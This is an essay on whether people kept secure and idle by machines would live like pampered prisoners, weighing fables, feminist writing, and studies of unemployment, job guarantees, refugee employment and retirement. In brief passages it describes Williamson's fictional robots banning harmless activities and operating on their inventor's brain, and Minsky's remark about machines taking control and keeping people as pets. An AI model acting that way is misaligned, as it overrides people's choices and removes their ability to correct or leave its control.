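# Whether people kept safe and idle by machines would live like pampered prisoners

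## What the comparison with prisoners and pets claims

A pampered prisoner is someone who gets food, housing, health care and protection whatever they do, but who has nothing they must do and cannot leave or change the arrangement. The phrase expresses a worry about artificial intelligence (AI), that people might live comfortably but badly if machines did all the necessary work and kept everyone from harm. Some writers express the same worry by comparing people to household pets. Both images are far older than computers, and most of the relevant evidence comes from people, and a few animals, whose lives were secure, idle or confined for reasons unrelated to machines.

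Many people share at least part of the worry. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people who live without ordinary jobs, cites a recent American poll in which 67 percent of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. People's beliefs about human needs are weak evidence of what humans need, and the poll concerned employment, which is only one part of the prisoner's situation. Writing the claim out as an argument helps show the other parts.

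1. Everyone has material security: reliable access to food, housing, health care and physical safety, whatever they do.
2. Everyone is idle: nobody has a task that anyone, themselves included, depends on.
3. Nobody can leave the arrangement or change it.
4. A life that is idle and offers no way out is worse than a life without those two features, even if it is secure.
5. So the people in this future have worse lives.

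The first three steps describe the imagined future, so someone who denies them is talking about a different future, perhaps a better one. The argument therefore depends on the fourth step, which has two difficulties.

The claim that a pampered prisoner is worse off can be read in two ways, depending on who the prisoner is compared with. On a modest reading, the prisoner is worse off than someone equally secure who also has something to do and is free to leave. Few people would deny this, but it leaves open how much worse off the prisoner is. On an ambitious reading, the prisoner is worse off than someone who is free, busy and poor, so people today ought to refuse a safe, idle life provided by machines even if refusing means more hunger and illness. Writers who use the prisoner image often intend the ambitious claim but argue only for the modest one.

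The other difficulty is that the fourth step combines idleness with having no way out. Votes and exits would not help if idleness did all the damage, because an idle person who was free to leave would be just as badly off. If having no way out did all the damage, giving everyone a job would not reduce the harm. The remedies differ so much that an argument that treats the two as one is of little practical use.

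Whether this future would be bad is also a separate question from whether it will happen. Chan and colleagues note that some economists and computer scientists expect AI to have modest or gradual economic effects, while others forecast a transformation in which paid work becomes unnecessary or unavailable. None of the five steps depends on who is right. The two questions are connected in only one way: how such a society came about would probably determine whether its members could still change it. If they could, the third step would be false and the comparison with prison would be much weaker. The rest of this discussion is about whether the life would be bad.

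### The dog, the caged bird and the pet

The oldest of the images is a fable attributed to Aesop, though it may well predate him. A surviving line by the Greek poet Archilochus, which asks how the scruff of someone's neck came to be so worn, seems to refer to it. Most later versions follow the one the Roman fabulist Phaedrus tells in *The Fables of Phædrus*. A wolf who has been living in the woods through snow and rain meets a well-fed dog and decides to join him. On the road he notices that a chain has rubbed the dog's neck. The dog explains that the household ties him up by day so that he will be quiet then and watchful at night. In return, he gets bread without asking and bones from his master's table. When the wolf learns that the dog may not go where he likes, he turns back, saying, "I would not be a king, to lose my liberty."

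This is the ambitious reading in its purest form, since the wolf prefers cold and hunger to the chain. But the dog in this telling is a poor match for a pampered prisoner, because he guards the door against thieves and the household depends on him. The Greek version by Babrius, reprinted in *The Fat Dog and Its Collar* on the classics blog Sententiae Antiquae, comes closer. There the dog has no duties. He says only that a generous man feeds him, and the same man forged his iron collar. In the retelling on the Library of Congress's page *The Wolf & the House Dog*, the wolf asks what he would have to do. The dog answers "Hardly anything", then lists barking at beggars, chasing people who carry canes, and fawning on the family. When the wolf asks whether he can go where he pleases, this dog says not always, and asks what difference it makes. Whether his not minding should count in favor of his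 life is a harder question than the fable's moral suggests.

The fable offers no evidence for its moral beyond the wolf's own preference, and the wolf is a special case because he knows how to live in the woods. A dog who grew up in the house might starve if he left through the open gate, in which case he has no exit, meaning a real ability to leave and live acceptably outside. Ancient and early modern storytellers also saw reasons to give up some freedom. In a Christian variant of a related fable, a wild ass jeers at a donkey for serving a human master, and then a lion eats the wild ass, who has no human to guard it. Thomas Bewick, who published an English Aesop in 1818, commented on the dog and the wolf that people in society have to give up some of their liberty for the good of the whole.

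In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), Mary Wollstonecraft applied the image to people. She compared women of the comfortable classes to caged birds, who "have nothing to do but to plume themselves". They get food and clothing without working for them, but "health, liberty, and virtue are given in exchange." Idleness and confinement go together here, as they do for the dog in Babrius, but Wollstonecraft also had a theory of how they do harm. She thought people acquire virtue under pressure. Struggling with the cares of life leaves less room for the vices that grow from idleness, and people who have pleasure within reach from birth never develop the strength of mind to put it aside. She believed the same thing happened to rich men, and borrowed Adam Smith's portrait of the nobility to show it. On her account, the damage comes from circumstances rather than women's nature, and it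 affects character before happiness.

Wollstonecraft also thought that the caged women helped to keep the cage shut. They preferred being queens for a short time to working for the plainer pleasures of equality, and they eventually came to despise the freedom they had not struggled for. In *The Caged Life*, the philosopher Bergès (2026) asks whether this is adaptive preference, in which people adjust their wants to the few options they have, or what existentialists call bad faith, which is roughly pretending to oneself that one has no choice. She concludes that both ideas help to make sense of Wollstonecraft's account but don't fully explain it. This seems plausible, because the women Wollstonecraft describes get a real benefit from the arrangement, a kind of power over men, and they stay partly because they enjoy using it.

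In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), the keepers are machines. Humanoid robots arrive in an American town under an instruction to serve and obey people and to guard them from harm, which they sincerely try to do. They forbid people to drive because driving is dangerous, and they ban kitchen knives, hand tools and most hobbies for the same reason. The man who invented the robots tries to stop them and fails. They operate on his brain, and he wakes up delighted with his creation. The main character, who has watched this, understands that he had better seem happy too, and he sits with his hands folded because nothing remains for him to do. This image fits the five steps better than any of the others. Williamson's people are safe and idle, they have no way out, and the robots that protect them also decide how they are to feel about it. But the story is fiction, and its outcome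 depends on a rule Williamson gave the robots, under which any risk at all outweighs any wish. It doesn't show how people would live under a keeper that let them take risks such as climbing mountains.

### The "comfortable concentration camp"

Betty Friedan gave the harshest version of the image. In *The Feminine Mystique* (1963), which helped start the second wave of American feminism, she called the suburban home a "comfortable concentration camp". Friedan had surveyed her Smith College classmates fifteen years after graduation and found many well housed, married and unhappy in a way they could not name. To explain their unhappiness, she drew on the psychoanalyst Bruno Bettelheim, who had been a prisoner in Dachau and Buchenwald and had described how inmates lost their adult interests and their ability to plan ahead. She granted that a suburban house is not a German camp, but argued that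 housewives underwent something similar when they "adjusted" to a life with no purpose of their own.

Friedan's phrase drew little attention or criticism at the time, Antler (1998) writes in *Betty Friedan, Feminism, and Jewish Identity*, although it broke an unstated taboo by comparing an ordinary social ill to the Holocaust. Friedan was Jewish, and Antler traces the link she made between the oppression of women and that of Jews to her childhood in Peoria, Illinois. Many left-leaning and liberal writers of those years also condemned American practices by comparing them to Nazi ones, without meaning to make light of the murders, according to *American Dreams and Nazi Nightmares*, the Jewish Book Council's review of Fermaglich's history of the period.

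Later critics were much less forgiving. The feminist writer bell hooks, in a passage that New Politics quotes, singled out the camp comparison as the high point of the book's narcissism and insensitivity. Critics also objected to the substance. The Nation's *Unreal Choices* recalls the complaint that Friedan wrote about middle-class women who could afford to give up paid work, and overlooked the millions who held mostly menial jobs. The New York Sun's *Reconsiderations* faults her for attacking the home and the women who had chosen it, instead of the culture that pushed women into it.

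Friedan's comparison of housewives to concentration camp inmates is tasteless, and it is also poor evidence about whether safe, idle people would live like pampered prisoners. Camp inmates had no security. They were starved, worked to exhaustion and killed, so what happened to their minds can show very little about what comfort does to people. The housewives were not idle, since small children depended on them all day. Friedan described the lack of a purpose that a woman had chosen for herself and could grow into, and even an extremely busy person can lack that. Her book belongs in this history because she insisted that a comfortable and even envied life could be stunting.

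The comparison with pets is gentler. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a journalist in 1970 that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. He said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Philosophers have since used that remark to argue that a pet isn't free, however kind its owner is. A prisoner has usually lived outside, remembers it and wants to go back, whereas a pet was born into its situation, often from ancestors that people bred to suit it. If machines took over running the world, the comparison with prisoners might better fit the adults who saw it happen, and the comparison with pets their great-grandchildren.

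### What prison takes away

The word "prisoner" suggests misery, but how much of the misery of real prisons would a pampered prisoner share? The standard list of the pains of imprisonment comes from *The Society of Captives* (1958), the sociologist Gresham Sykes's study of a maximum-security prison for men in Trenton, New Jersey. Sykes thought that modern imprisonment hurt mainly through five deprivations, each partly by undermining the prisoner's view of himself as a competent adult.

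| Deprivation | What it meant in Trenton | For a pampered prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Walls, separation from family and friends, condemnation by the free community | No way out, but family and friends are there and nobody condemns anyone |
| Goods and services | Enough food and basic medical care, few comforts or personal belongings | Spared |
| Heterosexual relationships | Life without women | Spared |
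| Autonomy | Rules and orders for the whole day, often without reasons | Remains, at least for the large decisions |
| Security | Constant closeness to violent men | Spared, since protection is the point of the arrangement |

Three of Sykes's five pains of imprisonment would disappear altogether. A fourth, the loss of liberty, would be reduced to confinement itself. Much of what his prisoners suffered under that heading was loneliness and disgrace, which a whole society under the care of machines would have no reason to feel. There would also be no world outside the confinement, which might make it easier to bear and would certainly make it harder to escape. Only the loss of autonomy would carry over more or less intact. Sykes reported that prisoners were especially bitter about small, unexplained rules, because having to obey without hearing a reason put grown men back in the position of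 children. People who live under a far more intelligent keeper could find themselves in the same position, even if the keeper were willing to explain, because they might be unable to follow the explanation.

Less than half of what makes prison bad carries over to a life of comfort, so anyone defending the comparison has to show that the part that does is serious on its own. That part also leaves out several things that the older images contain. Idleness is not on Sykes's list, though it is central to Wollstonecraft's complaint. Sykes's prisoners in Trenton knew that they were badly off, unlike the house dog who sees no difference, and they did not have to wonder whether the human race still had a use.

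Together, the images and Sykes's list suggest five possible sources of harm. Idleness is the lack of any task that someone depends on, and it differs from leisure that a person chooses for its own sake. Confinement is being unable to leave. Dependence means that the keeper could withdraw the food or change the rules at will, even if they never do. Contentment can mislead when people are satisfied only because they have stopped wanting what they cannot have. Finally, people may suffer from not being needed, which is close to idleness but not the same. A man who lives on the vegetables he grows has a task he depends on, but nobody else needs him.

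In real lives these five features don't always occur together, so they can be tested. A lottery winner may be idle but free. The dog in Phaedrus's fable is chained but has useful work. Some prisons are comfortable, and many zoo animals eat better than their wild relatives. No one has lived with all five features at once under the care of machines, so the evidence has to come from groups that share one or two of them. Chan and colleagues say that none of the groups they review is a direct analogue of any particular future.

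### How researchers measure a good life

Any test of step four also needs a way to tell whether a life is going badly. Researchers have several, which do not always give the same result. Chan and colleagues sort them under headings that most psychologists would accept.

Life satisfaction is a person's own judgment of their life as a whole. Surveys commonly ask people to rate it from 0 to 10, or to say how far they agree with a sentence such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal." Affect is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment or day to day. Researchers may ask how strongly people have lately felt each emotion on a list, or have them rate how they felt during each episode of the previous day. Eudaimonic well-being, from Aristotle's word for flourishing, is how far a life has purpose, growth and self-direction. Researchers also measure it with questionnaires. For mental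 health, they use short screening forms for signs of distress, or a clinician's diagnosis of a condition such as depression. Some studies add physical health, mortality, or tests of memory and reasoning.

These instruments record different things, so their results need not change together. People rate how yesterday felt from memory, but they rate their lives against a standard set by their ambitions and the people around them. According to Chan and colleagues, people who lose their jobs against their will become markedly less satisfied with their lives, and their mental health suffers, but their day-to-day mood often stays about the same. This is presumably partly because many people do not much enjoy being at work, so a day without it need not feel worse. Retired people show a milder split between the measures. Those who retired by choice generally have high mood and satisfaction, though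 their sense of purpose may drop slightly. A researcher who measured only mood would therefore conclude that losing a job does little harm.

Each measure would also have its own flaw when applied to a pampered prisoner. A person could be in an excellent mood even if somebody else ran their whole life. People rate their life satisfaction against a standard, and in a world where nobody works or decides anything, they might lower that standard until their lives met it. Eudaimonic questionnaires have the reverse problem. They count autonomy as part of well-being, so a person with no say over their life who answers truthfully will score lower on that part, and the low score is not independent evidence that having no say has hurt them. (The items on purpose and growth do not have this problem.) Screening forms for mental health can show that someone is not in distress, but a good life requires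 much more than that. Nearly all of these instruments rely on self-report, and the inventor in Williamson's story would probably have scored well on every one of them the morning after his operation.

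## What happens to people who have nothing they must do

Marie Jahoda, an Austrian social psychologist who began studying unemployment in the 1930s, gave the best-known explanation of why idleness might harm people even though it leaves them more time for friends, sleep and whatever else they enjoy. She distinguished a job's manifest function, earning a living, from its latent functions, the benefits people get from working that weren't their reason for taking the job. Chan and colleagues list the five she named: structured time, contact with others, regular activity, status and identity, and a share in a purpose larger than one's own. Jahoda believed that unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose these five things, and she considered time structure the most important.

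The psychologist David Fryer blamed lost income instead. People who are short of money cannot plan, because the next bill may upset their plans. Fryer thought this loss of control over the future caused most of their distress. He also doubted that only paid work provides the latent benefits. A choir or a football club also has fixed hours, company and a common purpose, but unemployed people often cannot afford to take part.

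If Jahoda is right, pampered prisoners with a secure income and nothing they must do would suffer much as the unemployed do today. If Fryer is right, material security would prevent most of the harm, but people need more than money to plan. Someone with plenty of money and no say over how their society is run might also find planning pointless, and the harm would then come from confinement rather than idleness.

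Creed and Macintyre compared the theories by surveying unemployed Australians about their well-being, their financial strain, and how far their lives still provided each of the five latent benefits. Financial strain predicted well-being best, which favors Fryer's theory. But status, time structure and collective purpose also helped predict it, which we would not expect from his theory alone. Chan and colleagues conclude that a full explanation needs both theories. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it cannot show what causes what. A depressed person may see their days as shapeless and their debts as crushing even if neither caused the depression.

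Social contact matters less than Jahoda supposed. According to Chan and colleagues, European surveys show that unemployed people do not necessarily see less of their friends and family, and some see more. They do drop out of clubs and expensive outings, but mostly because they are poor. A pampered prisoner with plenty of money would presumably keep going to clubs and on outings.

### A village without work

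Jahoda's theory grew out of fieldwork she did as a young woman. In 1929 the textile factory closed in Marienthal, a village about twenty miles southeast of Vienna, and nearly every family lost its wages. Two years later a team of psychologists from Vienna came to study the village. Their book, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel's *Marienthal* (1933), is still the most detailed account of a whole community with almost no work.

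The team did not want villagers to feel like specimens, so every researcher had to do something useful in the village. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932), written by one of the team's leaders, describes how they handed out secondhand clothes, ran sewing and gymnastics classes, provided medical help, and took notes on what they saw. The women liked the sewing class but not keeping household accounts, so the researchers eventually made them promise to keep accounts if they wanted the class to continue. By the end, the researchers had records on 478 families, life histories of 62 people, time sheets from 80 people, and meal lists from 40 families (Migrant Knowledge, 2020).

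The researchers were most surprised by a finding about time. From behind a window on the main street, they counted how often people stopped as they walked. Of 68 men, 39 stopped three times or more and only six did not stop at all. Of 32 women, three stopped three times or more and twelve did not stop at all. The men also walked more slowly, and 88 out of 100 had given up wearing a watch.

Men had to record on the time sheets what they had done in each hour of a day, and many could not. One man of thirty-three put down an hour for waking his sons. For the hour from ten to eleven he wrote, "In the meantime midday comes around." The researchers sorted a hundred men's mornings and afternoons by main activity. Not counting men who were playing cards at the Workmen's Club, they classed 35 of the mornings and 41 of the afternoons as idleness, such as sitting at home or standing about in the street.

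The villagers did not use their free time for things they had previously been too busy to do. Library loans fell by half, although borrowing was free. Politics had been at the center of village life, but people now left their parties even when membership cost nothing, and ignored free newspapers. Jahoda and colleagues explained that someone with two free hours in the evening has to decide how to use them, while someone who is free all day can keep putting things off until the day is over.

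All this fits Jahoda's later theory well, but the people of Marienthal were also extremely poor, and hunger alone can make people slow and listless. Residents lived on about one schilling a day each. Half of their suppers were coffee and a little bread, and most families ate meat once a week at most, usually horse. Relief payments shrank the longer a person was out of work and could eventually stop.

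In the team's own figures, villagers' mood closely followed their income, which fits Fryer's theory. Those Lazarsfeld classed as still hopeful and making efforts had an average income of 34 schillings a month, the resigned had 30, and those who had given up had 23.

A comparison between husbands and wives goes some way toward separating the two causes. Wives were as poor as their husbands and lived in the same houses, but they still had cooking, washing and mending to do, and poverty made that work harder. Housework took up 75 of a hundred women's mornings. Jahoda and colleagues found no sign that women had lost their sense of time as the men had, so poverty alone probably doesn't explain what happened to the men. (It isn't a clean comparison, since the men had also lost the standing of a breadwinner.)

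But having necessary work did not make the women content. Nearly all of them wanted to go back to the factory, though they remembered it as exhausting, with housework afterward that lasted late into the night. One woman of twenty-nine said it was "not only for the money" and complained of being stuck between her own four walls. Her family depended on her all day, so she had work she had to do, but she missed company and having somewhere else to be.

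The researchers judged that only about 7 percent of families in Marienthal had collapsed, while 70 percent were resigned and 23 percent unbroken. The first months were the most frightening, and some activities later recovered. The theater club put on four productions in 1929 and ten in 1930. Most people coped by wanting less. Marienthal schoolchildren asked for Christmas presents that would have cost, on average, a third as much as the ones children in nearby villages wanted. The researchers may have seen an unusually passive group, because sixty people, most of them young, had already emigrated.

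### A guaranteed job in the same town

In October 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria began something like the reverse experiment. In Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, it guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for nine months or more. Kasy and Lehner, who helped design the program, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

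They matched the first 62 participants in pairs by age, sex, education, health and work history, and randomly chose which member of each pair would start work first. The early group had jobs by December, while the other group had to wait until April. A survey in February could therefore compare people who were working with very similar people who were not working yet.

Some participants took subsidized jobs with ordinary employers, but most joined a new social enterprise, where they restored furniture, looked after public gardens or helped elderly neighbors. The work paid the minimum wage for the occupation, around €1,500 a month. According to an INET Oxford policy briefing, people could turn down a job and keep their full unemployment benefits. Nobody who received an offer turned it down.

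The table gives average scores on scales from 0 to 1, where higher is always better. The last column is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in favor of the working group.

| Outcome | Working | Still waiting | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.003 |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Overall well-being | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
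| Regular activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Social interaction | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Freedom from anxiety symptoms | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Freedom from depression symptoms | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

People with jobs were clearly better off, but the experiment does not settle the dispute between Jahoda and Fryer. Monthly income rose from €888 to €1,280, and relief from financial strain was one of the largest improvements. Time structure, which Jahoda emphasized most, improved least of her five benefits of work. In their conclusion, Kasy and Lehner describe large gains in time structure and collective purpose, but only 43 people answered most of the survey, so the differences on those two could easily be due to chance. The clearest gain apart from money was in recognition by other people.

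The improvement was still there a year later. Participants averaged 0.65 on an index that combines all five latent benefits with freedom from financial strain, against 0.52 for long-term unemployed people in similar towns, though fewer than a third of the people Kasy and Lehner approached in those towns replied. In February 2021, people who had only just begun their training and were still waiting for their jobs already rated their social status higher than the unemployed in those towns did, so the promise of a job may have been enough to raise it a little. The program cost the employment service about €388 more per person each month than ordinary support, almost exactly what participants gained in income.

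### Cash without work in a refugee camp

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) tested what work adds beyond pay by giving one group in Bangladesh's Rohingya refugee camps a job and another group the same money without work. About 780,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh in 2017 to escape ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. Bangladesh does not let them take formal jobs and restricts their movement. Adults in the sample spent about eight hours a day on what the researchers recorded as leisure, which included naps and sitting idle. They often asked aid workers for *haather kaaj*, literally something to keep one's hands busy.

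The researchers recruited 745 people aged 18 to 45, about a third of them women, and randomly assigned their 149 camp blocks to three groups for eight weeks. Everyone answered a short weekly survey.

| Group | Blocks | Work | Weekly pay | Gain on well-being index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 33 | None | 50 taka ($0.60) | Baseline for comparison |
| Cash | 33 | None | 450 taka ($5.30) | 0.06, possibly chance |
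| Employment | 83 | About three days a week, 2.5 hours a day | 450 taka on average | 0.21 |

The employees' job was to walk around their block four times each working day and record on picture sheets what fifteen neighbors were doing. The researchers told them that aid organizations would use the information to improve services. The employees made many mistakes at first but few after the third week, so they were evidently trying.

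The index combines standardized measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability. Employment improved all seven. Its effect on the index was more than three times that of cash, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Workers also reported less illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where gains would be hard to fake to please an employer. Their depression scores fell by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 in a separate trial of a yearlong counseling program for Rohingya mothers. These improvements are modest in absolute terms, but they came from only a part-time job counting neighbors. Cash without work also clearly improved one of the seven measures, life satisfaction.

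After eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues unexpectedly offered the workers one more week of work, using a procedure that rewarded them for honestly stating the lowest wage they would accept. About 70 percent were willing to work for nothing. They could then choose between the unpaid work and up to 200 taka for answering a short survey. About 55 percent of all the workers turned down even 200 taka, roughly an average participant's savings, and chose to work for free. Nearly everyone who had wanted the extra week then did the work. These people were poor enough to sell part of their food rations, so politeness is unlikely to explain their choice.

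Hussam and colleagues could test some explanations for why the work helped better than others, and they found little support for several of Jahoda's latent functions. Some workers got a calendar showing all their workdays in advance and others heard their schedule week by week, but the calendar made no difference to well-being. That is only a weak test of time structure, because even workers without a calendar had set times to go out and count. Workers had few extra conversations, and those took place on days off. Relief from boredom did not seem to explain the benefit either, since people who had been more idle at the start gained no more than the others.

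The best candidate explanation is people's sense of their worth to their families. Participants ranked themselves on a scale where 10 was the person who brought the most value to their family. Employment raised this ranking, but cash alone did not. The difference came almost entirely from men, who ranked themselves higher when they earned the money and lower when they were given it. Men's depression scores fell with work and rose slightly with cash alone, while women's improved somewhat with either. Families got the same amount of money in both cases, so having earned it was apparently what mattered to these men. The researchers did not vary family worth separately, however, and say they cannot rule out the other explanations.

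If they are right, the harm in the camp came less from empty hours than from having no recognized role. Entertainment would then be unlikely to solve the problem, and idleness would be hard to separate from not being needed, at least among men brought up to provide for a family.

The experiment's great strength as evidence about pampered prisoners is that it held money constant, which neither the Marienthal study nor the job guarantee did. It also has several weaknesses. The participants were in deep poverty and the cash they received was a small sum, so the experiment did not test security without work. Most had symptoms of depression when the study began, and many had lost relatives to the violence in Myanmar. The work was light, part-time and for a considerate employer, and it lasted only eight weeks. Women could take part only if their husbands agreed.

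Unlike the people of Marienthal, the refugees also lived in confinement, so they resemble the prisoner more closely. Work helped them even though their confinement stayed the same. But a job may be worth more to people who can't travel, study or start a business than to people who can. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit would remain in a rich place where people were free to come and go.

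### What losing a job does to health

Most of the evidence from richer countries concerns people who lost a job they wanted to keep. Illness can cause job loss as well as result from it, so researchers follow the same people for years, or study factory closures and mass layoffs, in which healthy and unhealthy workers lose their jobs together.

Both methods indicate that unemployment itself lowers life satisfaction and worsens mental health. Chan and colleagues add that lost income explains only part of the decline, and that the decline grows the longer a person stays out of work. It is less certain whether these effects last after people return to work. Many studies have found "scars" in people who had long since returned. A recent American study with newer methods cast doubt on these findings, but a German team applied the same methods and still found effects five years after people had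 started new jobs.

The most alarming figures come from Denmark, where workers who lost their jobs in plant closures had a death rate 79 percent higher than otherwise expected in the year of the loss, and still 11 percent higher twenty years later, according to Chan and colleagues. Suicide, traffic accidents, alcohol-related disease and mental illness all contributed. Because few people of working age die in any given year, the number of additional deaths was much smaller than these percentages may suggest. But Denmark has one of the world's more generous welfare states, so these workers should have fared fairly well if replacing part of their income were enough to protect them.

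Daily mood, by contrast, often doesn't change much after a job loss, so by that measure a pampered prisoner might be fine. But average mood can stay the same while a minority become desperate, and the Danish deaths suggest that some people do. The deaths also make it harder to argue that unemployed people rate their lives poorly only because they think they should.

Still, unemployed people differ from pampered prisoners in ways that probably make unemployment worse. They lose their jobs suddenly and against their will, and money usually gets tighter, even in Denmark. Their neighbors still work, and their society expects adults to have a job. Most retired people, who also have no job, cope far better. The studies therefore show that losing work can seriously harm people whose basic needs are largely met, but they cannot show that a lifetime without work would do the same.

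### Fifteen minutes with nothing to do

Laboratory experiments can study idleness without poverty or stigma, though only for very short periods. *Idleness Aversion and the Need for Justifiable Busyness* (Hsee, Yang and Wang, 2010) describes an experiment in which volunteers filled in a survey and were told that the next one would not be ready for fifteen minutes. They could hand in the first survey nearby and sit out the wait, or walk to a more distant drop-off point and back (Association for Psychological Science, *To Make One Happy, Make One Busy*). They got a piece of candy either way.

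When people had no reason to walk, they tended to stay put. When the two places offered different candy, more of them made the trip, although the candy was hardly worth the effort. Those who walked felt happier afterward than those who sat and waited. Happier people might simply be more willing to walk, but people who had no choice about being busy were happier too. Hsee and his coauthors concluded that people dread idleness but need a justification, even a flimsy one, to keep busy.

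This is weak evidence for a claim about whole lives. The World Database of Happiness, an archive of research findings, lists the work of Hsee and colleagues as ineligible because the studies used no valid measure of happiness. No one seems to have published an attempt at direct replication, so the result rests largely on the original two experiments. Fifteen minutes in a waiting room is also an unusual kind of idleness, because the volunteers had come to do something and were waiting to start.

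The idea that people need a reason to be active is more useful, because it fits what happened outside the laboratory. The men of Marienthal had a free library and all day to read, but they read less than before. Hussam and colleagues point out that their refugees could have organized something like the counting job among themselves at any time, but nobody had. If people become active only when they have a reason to, a society that removes every necessity cannot count on its members to take up projects of their own, even if those projects would make them happier.

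Hsee's team reached the paternalistic conclusion that, since people will not choose pointless activity, governments could make idle citizens happier by having them build useless bridges. Similarly, a householder could let in a few mice so that an idle housekeeper has something to clean up. A British Psychological Society article describes these proposals with some amusement. But the Rohingya workers believed that aid organizations would use their counts, and the workers' gains seem to have come from feeling valuable to their families. Building a useless bridge might give people the same benefit only until they learned that it was useless.

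## Why some people without work live well

Most retired people live well without a job. According to Chan and colleagues, more than 90 percent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, and that share has been stable for decades. Adults over sixty rate their lives about as highly as the average American does. Relatively few are depressed or anxious, even though their health is declining and their incomes have usually fallen. If being without a job were enough to cause the harm that researchers find among the unemployed, tens of millions of retirees would suffer it too.

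Chan and colleagues' review compares the unemployed and the retired with several other groups, including lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states. They conclude that people do better without work if they chose not to work and keep some control afterward, if they find the benefits of a job elsewhere, and if their society accepts and supports people without jobs. They picked the studies by judgment instead of following a fixed protocol, so their conclusion is an interpretation of a large literature. Nobody has measured the three influences side by side.

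Pampered prisoners, by definition, have no choice about being kept safe and idle. But they could still have hobbies, and nobody would look down on them for not working if nobody worked. How badly they would fare therefore depends on whether choice, hobbies or freedom from stigma matters most.

### Paths through retirement

Average well-being can be high even when a minority are miserable. Mo Wang (2007), in *Profiling retirees in the retirement transition and adjustment process*, looked for such a minority by sorting two samples of American retirees, of 994 and 1,066 people, according to how their psychological well-being changed over time. Chan and colleagues report that about 70 percent stayed much the same, and about 25 percent got worse at first and then recovered. The remaining 5 percent improved steadily, often after leaving stressful or unhappy circumstances. Wang found no group that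 got worse and stayed worse, but the samples included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, so they would miss anyone who died sooner because of retirement's harms.

Satisfaction changed somewhat differently among retirees elsewhere. *Changes of Life Satisfaction in the Transition to Retirement* (Pinquart and Schindler, 2007), a study of 1,456 German retirees, found one group whose satisfaction fell at retirement and then held steady or rose, and another whose satisfaction jumped at retirement but declined overall. *Retirement and life satisfaction among middle-aged and older adults*, a study of 532 people in Singapore, identified retirees who became less and less satisfied. They had less social support and higher incomes than the retirees whose satisfaction rose, so a higher income evidently did not prevent the decline.

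What people lose by retiring also depends on the job they leave. Their sense of purpose drops slightly on average, but it rises for many people of lower social status and for those whose jobs were physically hard and gave them little control, apparently because work had made it harder for them to have a purpose.

### Chosen and forced idleness

Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees say they were forced to stop working, usually by illness, a layoff or a relative who needed care. Chan and colleagues report that these people do much worse than those who chose to retire, and resemble the unemployed. The difference remains when researchers allow for health, income, the kind of job people had and other events in their lives. People who leave work to spend time with family or pursue an interest don't show the steep declines in mental health found among people forced out by an employer or poor health.

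These studies are weakened by relying mostly on retirees' own accounts of whether they had a choice. Someone enjoying retirement may remember a layoff as a lucky chance to get out, and someone depressed may remember a free decision as pressure. The size of the gap between retirees who had a choice and those who didn't is therefore uncertain, though it would be surprising if this bias explained all of it.

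In one study that Chan and colleagues describe, mothers' well-being depended mainly on whether their situation matched their wishes, and much less on whether they had a job. The mothers who fared worst were at home and wanted to work. They were worse off even than mothers who had to work for the money and would have preferred to be at home. This fits the unhappiness Friedan found among her classmates without implying that home life harms women in general. But being miserable at home could also be what makes some women want a job. These mothers were not idle, so the finding concerns the effect of unwanted circumstances of any kind.

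People can live the way they want without having chosen to, like someone who would happily fish every day and has no alternative. If living the way they want is enough, some pampered prisoners would be content and others wretched, depending on temperament. But even the happy angler has lost something if people also need the choice itself. The studies of forced retirement can't separate these two possibilities, because most people who are forced out of work also wanted to stay.

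### Retiring from unemployment

German pension rules required many long-term unemployed people on means-tested benefits to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension, so the timing of their retirement was at least partly out of their hands. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) used survey data from 1984 to 2009 to study people like them, comparing 696 people who retired after at least two years of unemployment with 2,115 who retired from a job.

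People who retired from a job were as satisfied afterward as before, at about 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who were unemployed before retiring, average satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47, though their days hardly changed, since they had no job before or after. Their household income, adjusted for family size, rose by about 6 percent, but men still showed a gain in satisfaction after adjustment for income, health and the end of job hunting. Among women, the gain was clear only for those who had also been unemployed earlier in life.

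Hetschko and colleagues attribute the rise to the norm to work, the expectation that able-bodied adults should have a job. They argue that people judge their lives partly by how well they meet society's expectations of someone in their position. An unemployed person of fifty-nine falls short of this norm, but as soon as the same person retires, society no longer expects them to have a job. The researchers add that hope keeps the unemployed unhappy, because they can't stop wanting work while they might still find it.

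They go further and blame the norm alone for the lasting harm of unemployment. They argue that retirement gave these people no new timetable or colleagues, so a lack of such things cannot have made them unhappy. This claim is too strong, because retirement also brings a secure pension and an end to dealings with the employment office, and either could be a relief. People may also have lowered their standards. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Jahoda's theory, under which a retired person with empty days should feel no better than an unemployed one.

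A stronger test is to follow men who stay unemployed while the men around them retire. *Why life gets better after age 50, for some* (van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues, 2022) did this for men between fifty and sixty-two in ten European countries. The earliest age for drawing a public pension differs between countries and sometimes between birth years, so two unemployed men of the same age can differ in whether their contemporaries have begun to retire. The study compared changes in depression among men who had passed their earliest pension age with changes among men who had not. None of the unemployed men had a pension or a disability benefit, and none worked ten hours a week or more.

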